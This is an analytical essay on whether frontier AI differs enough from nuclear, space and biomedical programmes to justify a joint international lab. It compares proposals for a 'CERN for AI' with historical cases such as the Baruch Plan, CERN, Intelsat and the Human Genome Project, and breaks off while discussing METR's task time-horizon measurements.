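# Does frontier AI differ enough from nuclear, space and biomedical research to justify a joint international lab?

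## What a joint international AI lab would be, and the claim that AI needs one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train these models today, at very high cost. Some researchers and officials think that states should do at least some of this work together in a joint international AI lab. Several states would fund and govern the lab, which would do AI research or build frontier models. People often call the idea "a CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954.

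Most strategic technologies began outside joint international labs. The United States built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project and put people on the Moon through Apollo, both national programmes, which the US government directed and mainly paid for. Biomedical research has also relied heavily on national funders. Advocates of a joint AI lab therefore need to explain how AI differs and why that difference calls for a shared lab and not just tighter laws, inspections or a treaty.

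### Weights, compute, AGI and superintelligence

A frontier model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called model weights. Developers start with random values, run text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this a vast number of times and save the resulting weights in files. Anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. Brundage points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that protecting weights from theft is the same as keeping them secret, because they are "just a list of numbers". He used to work on policy at OpenAI and has made one of the more detailed cases for a joint lab. Some developers give their weights away, and users can download these open-weight models and run them on their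 own hardware. The French company Mistral unveiled a new one in October 2026, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Specialists often measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Frontier training needs large data centres full of specialised chips, so outsiders can track compute more easily than ideas or code, and some plans for controlling AI define their limits in terms of compute. But these limits become less strict over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early survey of what international bodies could do about AI, cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. To the extent that this fall comes from better algorithms rather than cheaper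 chips, increasingly capable models can be trained within a fixed FLOP limit.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Definitions vary, so a forecast or treaty clause about AGI is hard to interpret unless it comes with one. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some of the proposed joint labs would not try to build either. Brundage's would eventually "safely scale AI well beyond human levels of intelligence", so it needs a much stronger justification.

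### Six bodies that share a name

In his biographical note in *A CERN for AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he first called for a "CERN for AI" in 2017. The phrase now covers many designs. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label. They include publicly funded counterweights to commercial labs, an international safety institute that tests models, ways to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and joint projects to build frontier models. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) divides the visions into five concepts and finds no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body. In a 2023 course paper, Wright identifies the most awkward ambiguity, which is whether the aim is to make AI safer or more capable.

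For the question of whether AI needs a joint lab, the two most important properties of a body are whether it trains frontier models itself and what happens to everyone else's training. Sorting bodies by these properties and by membership gives six kinds.

| Kind of body | Likely members | Does it train frontier models? | Other frontier training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public research institute | European states, or a group of democracies | Not necessarily | Continues |
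| Model-testing or safety centre | As many states as will join | No, it studies models that companies build | Continues |
| Lab for states outside the US and China | Middle powers | Yes, or it tries to | Continues |
| US-led coalition project | The US, its allies, American companies | Yes | Continues in China at least |
| US–China lab | Both leading powers, perhaps others | Yes | Depends on the agreement |
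| Exclusive lab | Ideally every state with large data centres | Yes | Stops, under a worldwide ban |

The public research institute is the most modest of these. Science|Business reports that the European Commission's scientific advisers want a facility to give academics the computing power and data that private technology companies now dominate. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) argues for a Multilateral AI Research Institute. According to Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission*, LAION, a group known for its open-source AI work, goes further and wants publicly funded alternatives to commercial AI, overseen by democratically elected institutions. The shared concern is who owns AI research and whom it serves, with little attention to catastrophe.

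The case for a testing or safety centre starts from the risks of AI. Chatham House, the London think tank, notes that Britain, the US, Japan and Canada have each created a national AI safety institute, but that no single global institution exists to research safer AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* outlines an AI Safety Project, a body like CERN with its own compute and engineers, which would obtain models by agreement with the companies. It also cautions that companies might not give the project enough access, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the places where frontier development happens. Marcus still favours a CERN for AI safety. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, also emphasises research, and takes the US Senate's AI roadmap as evidence that legislators put regulation that supports innovation ahead of investment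 in studying AI risk.

Other proposals are for bodies that would build AI themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) addresses what it calls bridge powers, states outside the American and Chinese camps. The reasons it gives for a joint effort are sovereignty, a larger say in global rules, and a market for dependable AI in high-value industries, and it cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It suggests that the partners concentrate on research that does not depend on matching others' scale, in order to reach the frontier and then track or even surpass it. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that itself wants a European lab, gives a reason to doubt that this would work. It says the successful companies got there by combining massive computing infrastructure with dense clusters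 of elite researchers, and that even DeepSeek, the Chinese company famous for its efficiency, needed infrastructure worth billions.

The European Union's own project sits awkwardly among these. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in Paris in February 2025 that "we want to replicate the success of CERN". A Commission spokeswoman later explained that the initiative normally aims at EU countries and that the reference to CERN is symbolic, which could leave out Switzerland, CERN's host, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. What Brussels has announced is mostly very large data centres. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, critics from a confederation of European AI laboratories deny that any of it follows the CERN model, because CERN rests on a treaty, takes only public money, and answers to no single nation,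 company or organisation. By that standard few of the six kinds would qualify, and a US-led project with private partners certainly would not. (CERN is itself working on AI: with Mistral it plans a model trained on particle collisions. That is a physics tool and has nothing to do with the proposals here.)

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led coalition, in the form of an allied public-private partnership, alongside three regulatory institutions: domestic rules, an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Such a partnership could reduce rivalry among allies, but it would leave the rivalry with China unchanged or sharpen it. A lab that included both the US and China would address that rivalry directly. It is also the hardest kind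 of joint lab to picture, since each government would have to share its most valuable technology with the state it most fears. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides as highly difficult, though it also says that safe AI could be a shared interest of the major powers.

An exclusive lab would end competition because rival projects would be banned. One version, called MAGIC, would keep high-risk research in a single institution and release breakthroughs only once they had proved safe. It would depend on a global moratorium on training above a set amount of compute. *We can prevent AI disaster* likens that limit to existing international controls on uranium, and concedes that the key missing component is the consent of the major countries and companies. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a similar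 plan, with one facility for all frontier training runs and an inspection agency alongside it. The agency would have leverage because only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of compute.

Brundage's plan falls between the exclusive lab and the rest. A small coalition of companies and countries would grow until it led the field by so wide a margin that reckless outsiders could not catch up even by ignoring safety altogether. He leaves open which countries would belong and how far the project would replace existing developers or work alongside them, and he acknowledges that different choices may lead to very different outcomes.

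### The argument in four steps

Advocates tend to supply the pieces of the case separately. Put together, they make an argument of this shape:

1. Frontier AI differs from nuclear, space and biomedical technology in specific ways. It advances faster, the same system serves civilian and military ends, its products copy at almost no cost, outsiders struggle to check what a developer is doing, private companies own it, and people might lose control of it.
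2. Those differences make separate national or corporate programmes more dangerous or less effective.
3. A joint lab handles the resulting problems better than regulation, inspection or a treaty.
4. So AI warrants a joint lab, even though governments left the earlier technologies largely to national programmes.

The advocates focus mostly on the claim about separate programmes. Brundage gives two practical reasons for it. First, expertise in safety and security is scattered, so the best cybersecurity engineer helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most advanced models. Second, several companies of similar capability are competing hard, so none of them has room to slow down when a safety problem turns up, whereas a single project with a long lead could take its time.

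The second reason is stronger, but it holds only while the lead lasts. Brundage would protect the lead with compute, talent and secure weights, and perhaps by dividing technical secrets among staff so that no single leaker could reveal them all. He admits that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, and outside trust is a large part of the reason to make it international.

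The Centre for Future Generations argues that a joint lab would be more effective than scattered efforts, which waste resources because frontier research rewards concentration. Its examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which support the value of scale. They are weak evidence for international ownership, since each is a single company that reached its scale without a treaty, and they would support a national programme equally well. Pooling may be the only way for a country that cannot afford this scale alone to take part in frontier research. This supports pooling as a way to catch up, but it does not show that pooling would reduce the danger of racing, and a new lab for middle powers might well add another competitor.

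Brundage also argues on moral grounds that because superhuman AI would put everyone on Earth at risk, everyone should share in its benefits, and neither a company's shareholders nor one country's citizens should control its development. This argument has force, but it also applies to nuclear weapons, which endanger people who had no say in building them. A reader who finds it decisive may conclude that states should have shared control of atomic energy too, as the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan after the Second World War. On that view, the historical pattern was a mistake, and a joint AI lab would be justified even if AI were no different from earlier technologies.

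The comparison between a joint lab and other remedies gets the least attention. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) observes that many international initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. It is easy to show that a joint lab would improve on this, but a binding treaty would too, so the improvement alone does not show that AI needs a lab. If states are unwilling to enforce rules on their developers, more shared research will not change that.

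The difficulty is greatest for an exclusive lab, because a ban on outside training needs inspectors to enforce it. If inspectors can do that, they could also enforce safety limits on national and corporate projects, so the lab would have to provide some further benefit. Otherwise, hidden projects will undermine the lab. Advocates can reply that the lab would help bring about inspection. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that access to jointly held technology could persuade states to accept stricter rules, which would make the lab a reward for signing an inspection treaty. The Future of Life Institute's pairing of a lab with an inspectorate fits that reasoning. Because this pairing makes the lab a complement to regulation, the third step of the argument has to show that the two together work better than inspection with a cheaper reward.

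### A test for each difference

Long lists of ways in which AI is unusual can give an impression of support that no single item provides. Each alleged difference should therefore face three questions:

1. Is the difference real, when the comparison is with what nuclear, space and biomedical research were actually like?
2. Does it count against national programmes, by making them more dangerous or less effective?
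3. Does it favour a joint lab over regulation, inspection or a treaty?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* points out that billions of people use AI every day, and says this sets it apart from nuclear resources and aviation. The contrast with aviation is debatable, but the contrast with nuclear technology is real. Such wide use is some reason to regulate AI internationally rather than leave it to each nation, because harmful products cross borders and one state's rules cannot fully protect its own people. It is not a reason to build a joint lab, which would do nothing about the models already in use. Common standards would apply to those models, and the paper describes how states could enforce them. States now bar flights from jurisdictions without certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they could likewise refuse AI from countries that fail an international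 check.

The answers can also depend on the kind of lab. High training costs weigh against a purely national effort in Switzerland or Canada, but much less so in the United States, where companies already pay them. So they can support the case for a lab for middle powers without affecting the case for an exclusive lab.

The test can understate the case for a joint lab because it considers differences one at a time, and differences that each look manageable alone may not be manageable together. For example, being easy to copy would be a minor problem in a harmless model, but it makes a dangerous one harder to contain. A difference that fails one of the test's questions may therefore still matter in combination with another, provided that the advocate can explain their combined effect and why a shared laboratory is the answer to it.

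## How nuclear, space and biomedical programmes were organised

Governments left earlier strategic technologies largely to national programmes in the case of the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, but several countries worked together on particle physics, communications satellites, the space station and the human genome. In 1946 the United States also offered, on conditions, to give up its atomic bombs and put the means of making them under an international authority. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of a technology states agreed to share, and why.

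### The Manhattan Project

Britain began the first concerted effort to build an atomic bomb, ahead of the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. It later paused its programme because the war left too few resources for it, and moved its expertise into the Manhattan Project as a junior partner, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The US Army ran the project, and the US government paid almost all of its cost, about $2 billion at the time. Churchill and Roosevelt agreed the terms of the partnership at Quebec in August 1943, and Canada also took part. Some of the uranium came from abroad. The world's richest ore was in the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, a site so secret that it disappeared from maps, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory.

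The Manhattan Project was therefore national in its command, funding and ownership of the result, though its people, ideas and uranium came from several countries. In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act stopped the US government from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. Few in Congress knew what Roosevelt had promised Churchill. Britain had already restarted its own programme but had to finish it alone, and it tested a bomb in October 1952. A country that joined a US-led AI project relying on a president's promise could lose access in the same way.

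### The plan for an international atomic monopoly

Some of the people closest to the bomb doubted early on that any one country could safely keep it to itself. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on international control. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Bohr mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether he was a security risk, though Bohr thought he had made an impression on the president. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union, with help from spies at Los Alamos, tested its first bomb about five years later, in August 1949.

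International control of atomic energy became official American policy in 1946. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee that gave the detailed work to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, provided the board's expertise in physics. The board's plan, the Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

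The plan centred on an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium mines, refine the ore, and make all the material that could be used in a bomb. It would also run its own reactors and research both military and peaceful uses. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, under licence and inspection, and the authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel. This fuel would be mixed with another isotope, which the consultants hoped would make it hard to turn into a weapon. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would be far behind the others if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases, and would continue its own work until the authority existed.

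The consultants wanted the authority to be an operator as well as an inspector because they thought that inspection alone would fail, and that an agency which only policed other people's work would not know enough to recognise new threats. They said it had to be "in the very forefront of technical competence in this field". No other official proposal has come so close to an exclusive AI lab. This part of the reasoning applies fairly well to AI, since inspectors who have never trained a frontier model may not know what to look for. It supports giving the inspectors a serious research laboratory, but does not by itself require that laboratory to be the only one.

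President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of it. The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid signalling mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch demanded swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He also returned mining and refining to private industry and wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call starting with the survey a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets first and the United States could then have withdrawn, having given up very little.

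Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then work out how to check on one another. Only the United States had any bombs, so it alone would have disarmed. The UN's atomic energy commission voted on Baruch's plan on 31 December, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet abstention amounted to a veto because the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

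Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. Neither government was negotiating in earnest by mid-1946. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Americans, who were rapidly bringing their troops home from Europe, would not surrender the bomb without firm guarantees. Baruch spent much of his effort on removing the veto, but his insistence on this probably made little difference. Critics pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a UN vote would not settle that.

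A more generous American offer might have done better. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal version but saw Baruch's as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Oppenheimer thought that Baruch had brought "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". But Stalin already had his own crash programme and deeply disliked foreign inspectors, so the possibility deserves little weight. Even a signed treaty would have relied on two technical assumptions that proved false: that denaturing made fuel safe, and that uranium was scarce enough for an authority to control it all by owning the mines.

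Nuclear arsenals became national because an attempt to internationalise them failed, not because governments had concluded that national control was better. This weakens any argument from tradition against a joint AI lab. But the failure is also a discouraging precedent for advocates of an exclusive lab, because the 1946 talks failed even though atomic bombs had just destroyed two cities and the United States had made a formal offer.

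### What nuclear cooperation produced instead

States did later cooperate in two ways, through a laboratory with no role in weapons and a system for inspecting plants that remained under national control.

Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* starts the laboratory's documentary record with a message from the French physicist Louis de Broglie to a cultural conference in Lausanne in 1949. A UNESCO resolution followed in 1950, then an interim agreement in February 1952 and the final convention in July 1953, which came into force in September 1954. Twelve states took part in the Paris conference that approved the convention, and the list kept by Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site, includes neutral Switzerland and communist Yugoslavia alongside members of NATO.

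Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation does "pure scientific and fundamental" research, publishes its results, and has "no concern with work for military requirements". The military exclusion was in the original text, reprinted by the FCDO (1960). Each member state has one vote in the governing council and contributes in proportion to its national income. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Members must help scientists and information to circulate, but they don't have to disclose anything they consider a matter of national security, so a government could join without opening up its weapons programme. Two founding members had such programmes: Britain tested its first bomb during the CERN talks, and France tested one in 1960.

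Hoos and Irgens, who are campaigning for a European CERN for AI, say CERN's founders were motivated by both science and independence. European physicists were leaving for America, and no single European country could match the superpowers' spending. Hoos and Irgens credit CERN's success partly to its long-term funding, which the treaty secures beyond any one election, and partly to a council on which each country has one scientific and one political delegate. Frazier adds that several members closed their own particle physics laboratories and moved the staff and money to Geneva. Members also accepted that they might not get contracts worth what they paid in.

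Even the United States eventually found it hard to compete with this arrangement. In 1992 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge accelerator in Texas, when CERN was planning a similar machine for nearly one-eighth of the cost. Congress cancelled the Texas project the following year. Countries found it easy to accept sharing because none expected to suffer militarily or commercially if another discovered a particle first.

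The inspection system grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which proposed that the United States share civilian nuclear know-how with countries that promised not to build weapons. The IAEA followed in 1957. Summerscales calls it a weaker version of the authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal board had wanted, because states and companies own the mines and reactors, while the agency sets standards and inspects. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that had exploded a bomb before 1967 could keep their arsenals and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for help with peaceful uses.

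The results were mixed. Summerscales notes that France, India and Pakistan all received civilian assistance and later built weapons. He adds that the treaty legitimised these programmes, but this is true only of the French one, because India and Pakistan never joined. The American and Soviet arsenals kept growing for decades, and world production passed 50,000 weapons. Still, nearly every country has now accepted rules that let countries keep their own nuclear plants, whereas plans for international ownership never produced a treaty.

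### Two space projects from one memo

Apollo and Intelsat had the same origin. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Vice-President Lyndon Johnson replied by recommending both a Moon landing and a worldwide system of communications satellites. Kennedy announced both plans in one speech that May.

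The United States ran the Moon landing programme alone. NASA directed it, Congress paid about $25 billion over its lifetime, and six crews landed between 1969 and 1972. In a speech at the United Nations in September 1963, Kennedy suggested a joint expedition with the Soviet Union, but it never happened. The United States needed no other country's consent to land on the Moon, and much of the landing's value lay in being an American achievement.

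An international organisation came to own the satellites, even though the United States had a long technical lead and could have paid for them alone. The US government wanted to impress developing countries by building the system with others. It also wanted to pre-empt the American telephone company AT&T, whose planned network would probably have served mainly rich countries. Some negotiation was unavoidable anyway, because other countries had to host ground stations and agree to reserve radio frequencies.

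Congress created a private company, Comsat, in August 1962 to lead American work on satellite communications. Comsat's board had six directors from the telecommunications carriers, six from the general public and three whom the president appointed. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat, with Comsat as its manager. The American negotiators had left out the United Nations and the developing countries, partly for speed and partly because they expected both to demand one vote per country.

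Each member's share of the votes reflected its expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent, and limits on later members' votes ensured that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. It could therefore block any decision, but to pass important ones it needed the support of members with a further 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held only 8.5 per cent, so at least one European government had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on matters such as the budget, contracts or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which those three countries could supply, so Europe could only delay such decisions.

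The Europeans accepted these terms because they had no satellites of their own and the United States had promised to renegotiate. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, reduced America's early control by capping its vote at 40 per cent and gradually moving management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Intelsat lasted in this form until 2001, when its members privatised it under pressure from competitors and fibre-optic cables.

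Forethought offers Intelsat as a model for a joint AGI project and calls it a "proof of concept" that countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. Intelsat did move quickly, flying its first satellite in April 1965 and covering every inhabited continent by 1969. But Comsat had ordered that first satellite before the other governments signed. The case shows that a country with a commanding lead can share the ownership and running of a system it already knows how to build, which is easier than inventing one together. Forethought also counts the worldwide spread of American culture among Intelsat's successes, though that surely had many other causes.

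Rockets and military satellites stayed outside Intelsat. The United States held a monopoly on the rockets, which had obvious uses as missiles. Armed forces set up separate satellites for secret communications, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to learn anything from them.

### The International Space Station

The International Space Station is the clearest case of former enemies building something together. President Reagan ordered a station in 1984, and Canada, Japan and a group of European states joined in 1988. Russia joined in 1993, partly because the US government wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers in civilian work after the Soviet collapse. Fifteen governments signed the current agreement in January 1998, the first module was launched that November, and crews have lived on board since November 2000. Estimates of the total cost exceed $100 billion, most of it paid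 by the United States.

The space station partners connected their programmes without merging them. Each state keeps legal jurisdiction over the modules it registers, and NASA coordinates the station as a whole. Partners contribute mostly hardware and services rather than money. They exchange the technical data needed to fit the parts together and run them safely, but a country can attach a laboratory without learning how its partners build their rockets.

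The United States and Russia came to depend on each other in space. Between the last shuttle flight in 2011 and the first crewed SpaceX flight in 2020, American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian rockets, and the arrangement continued after Russia annexed Crimea. But the partnership has never included China. A 2011 US law bars NASA from working directly with Chinese agencies without special clearance, and China has built its own station. The American precedent for working with a rival therefore involves a weakened Russia that had useful skills to offer, while the United States chose to exclude China, the rival that matters most in AI.

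### The Human Genome Project

Two American agencies, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, launched the Human Genome Project in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. The project had no founding treaty or central laboratory. Twenty centres in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China divided up the sequencing, with money from their own national funders and charities. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for about a third of the work. The project finished in April 2003 and cost American taxpayers about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

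A rule about sharing data kept the Human Genome Project's centres working together. At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, the leading centres agreed to put new stretches of DNA sequence online within about a day, free for anyone to use. This stopped any centre or country from hoarding results and let the others see quickly who was doing their share.

The rule also helped a competitor, Celera, which the biologist Craig Venter started in 1998 to sequence the genome faster and sell access to its database. Celera could download the public project's results every day and add them to its own, but the public scientists did not have the same access to Celera's. They sped up their work, and the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. Openness achieved its main purpose, which was to keep the genome in the public domain. The public scientists could accept helping a rival because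 a DNA sequence on a public server did not seem dangerous. A joint AI lab that thought its models might be dangerous could not be so relaxed about sharing them.

### What states shared and what they kept

The table lists the main cases. Its dollar totals for the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the space station and the genome project are commonly quoted round figures from different decades, so they show only the rough scale.

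| Programme | Dates | Cost | Members | Control | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | 1941–46 | About $2 billion | US, with Britain and Canada as junior partners | US Army | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| Baruch Plan | Proposed 1946, never adopted | None | UN members | An international authority, with no veto over penalties | Department of Energy |
| CERN | In force since 1954 | Members pay by national income | 12 European states at first | Council, one vote per state | CERN |
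| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1957 and 1968 | Members' dues | Nearly all states | States run their plants, the agency inspects | Summerscales |
| Apollo | 1961–72 | About $25 billion | US | NASA | Forethought, for its origin |
| Intelsat | 1964–2001 | Comsat raised $200 million from investors | US, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia at first | Votes by use: US 60.1% at first, at most 40% from 1973 | Forethought |
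| International Space Station | Agreement 1998, crewed since 2000 | Over $100 billion | 15 governments | Each state controls its own modules, NASA coordinates | Intergovernmental agreement of 1998 |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | About $2.7 billion to the US | Centres in six countries | The centres and their funders | Bermuda data rules of 1996 |

States shared basic science, expensive infrastructure and data, but kept weapons, rockets and military satellites under national control. Each successful joint project had a workable way to separate the two. CERN's founding treaty excluded military work, the space station partners kept their hardware separate except where it met at the docking ports, and Intelsat's members left secret communications to their armed forces. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed dividing the nuclear industry itself into safe and dangerous activities, and counted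 the use of denatured fuel as safe, but denaturing could not reliably prevent the fuel's use in weapons.

Intelsat and the space station suggest that a leading country shares a programme when partners have something it needs, such as ground stations, political goodwill or a reliable rocket. It shares more readily when the terms leave it in charge at the start. Cost pushed European countries into CERN, but cost alone does not explain why states shared, since the United States paid for Apollo by itself even though it cost far more than CERN. Small founding groups also helped. CERN began with twelve members and Intelsat with a handful of American allies, and both let others in later.

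The Manhattan Project is a partial exception, since the United States and Britain shared weapons work. They did so during a world war, against a common enemy they believed was building the same bomb, and the sharing stopped within about a year of victory. An advocate of a joint AI lab could fairly say that fear of a common danger can overcome the usual reluctance to share. But the danger in 1943 was another country, and countries have more experience of uniting against a rival country than against a technology.

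### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Writers on AI have taken most of their lessons from the nuclear part of this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it. Some study the 1940s, when scientists foresaw the bomb and tried to control it. Others borrow from deterrence theory, the IAEA and arms control treaties, or the safety regulation of nuclear power stations.

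These authors broadly agree on how AI resembles nuclear technology. Both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and could do harm on a global scale. The authors also agree on much of what weakens the comparison. AI is software, whereas nuclear technology depends on physical material. AI also advances faster, private companies lead its development, and outsiders find it harder to monitor. Nothing has yet persuaded governments of its danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Most of the authors also avoid calling the competition over AI an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy.

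Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads bring it little extra security, so rivals can eventually stop building them at little risk. No similar point is in sight for AI, which would make restraint harder. Some of their other contrasts suggest that restraint could be easier now. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other, whereas today's great powers have more in common and far more information about each other.

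Hatz rejects the argument, common among critics of proposals for an "IAEA for AI", that differences like these make the analogy useless. Her main finding is that authors use nuclear history for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike. One purpose is to provide vocabulary. Deterrence theory gives analysts a precise way to describe a standoff between AI powers, including how it would differ from the nuclear one. Another purpose is to warn. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she covers, conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead, and from the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the superpowers agreed to limits only once each was vulnerable to the other. A difference between the technologies can also be a warning, as when a study shows that a method that worked for uranium will fail for software.

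The remaining use of this history is to widen the range of options that people will discuss. American officials once seriously proposed an international monopoly on the most dangerous technology of their time, so a similar proposal for AI is not absurd on its face. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea on this basis. The precedent does make the idea respectable, but it does not show that it would work. The same history also gives the best reason to doubt that states would agree to an exclusive AI lab.

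Hatz's conclusion also partly reflects how she chose her material. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI. Authors who think the comparison is worthless are unlikely to have written a study that met these criteria. Her review is therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weaker evidence of how useful it is.

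She also passes on two cautions from the authors themselves. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project, observes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can test how 1946 would have gone with a different negotiator. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the early nuclear years are a single case, that one large shock could have changed its course, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American. They advise readers to learn more from the many decisions within the episode than from how it ended.

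The space and biomedical programmes add more cases, but the sample is still biased towards successes. CERN, Intelsat, the space station and the genome project are famous because they succeeded. Joint projects that were abandoned in committee, or after a single speech like Kennedy's, left much less to study, so the surviving examples probably make international cooperation look easier than it was.

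## The speed of AI progress and the time it takes to found an institution

International projects start slowly. CERN's founders took almost five years to get from a first proposal to a treaty in force, and frontier AI changes a great deal in less time than that. Advocates and critics of a joint lab draw opposite conclusions from this mismatch. Knowing how the speed of AI progress is measured helps in weighing their arguments, because the best-known measure no longer works well for the newest models.

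### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

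P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not to how long a model can work alone, as readers often assume. Models usually finish the tasks faster than people do. The human times come from people new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would need less time. The tasks also have clear goals and a computer can score them, which is not true of most jobs. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the headline figure describes 50 per cent success, which nobody would accept from an employee. METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, which are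 shorter but have grown at a similar rate. His objection therefore bears more on how far to trust today's models than on how fast they improve.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
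| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's January 2026 revision (METR, 2026), and the last from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The intervals widen because METR had few tasks hard enough for the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and people had done just 5 of those 31 under timed conditions. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

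### How fast the horizon doubles

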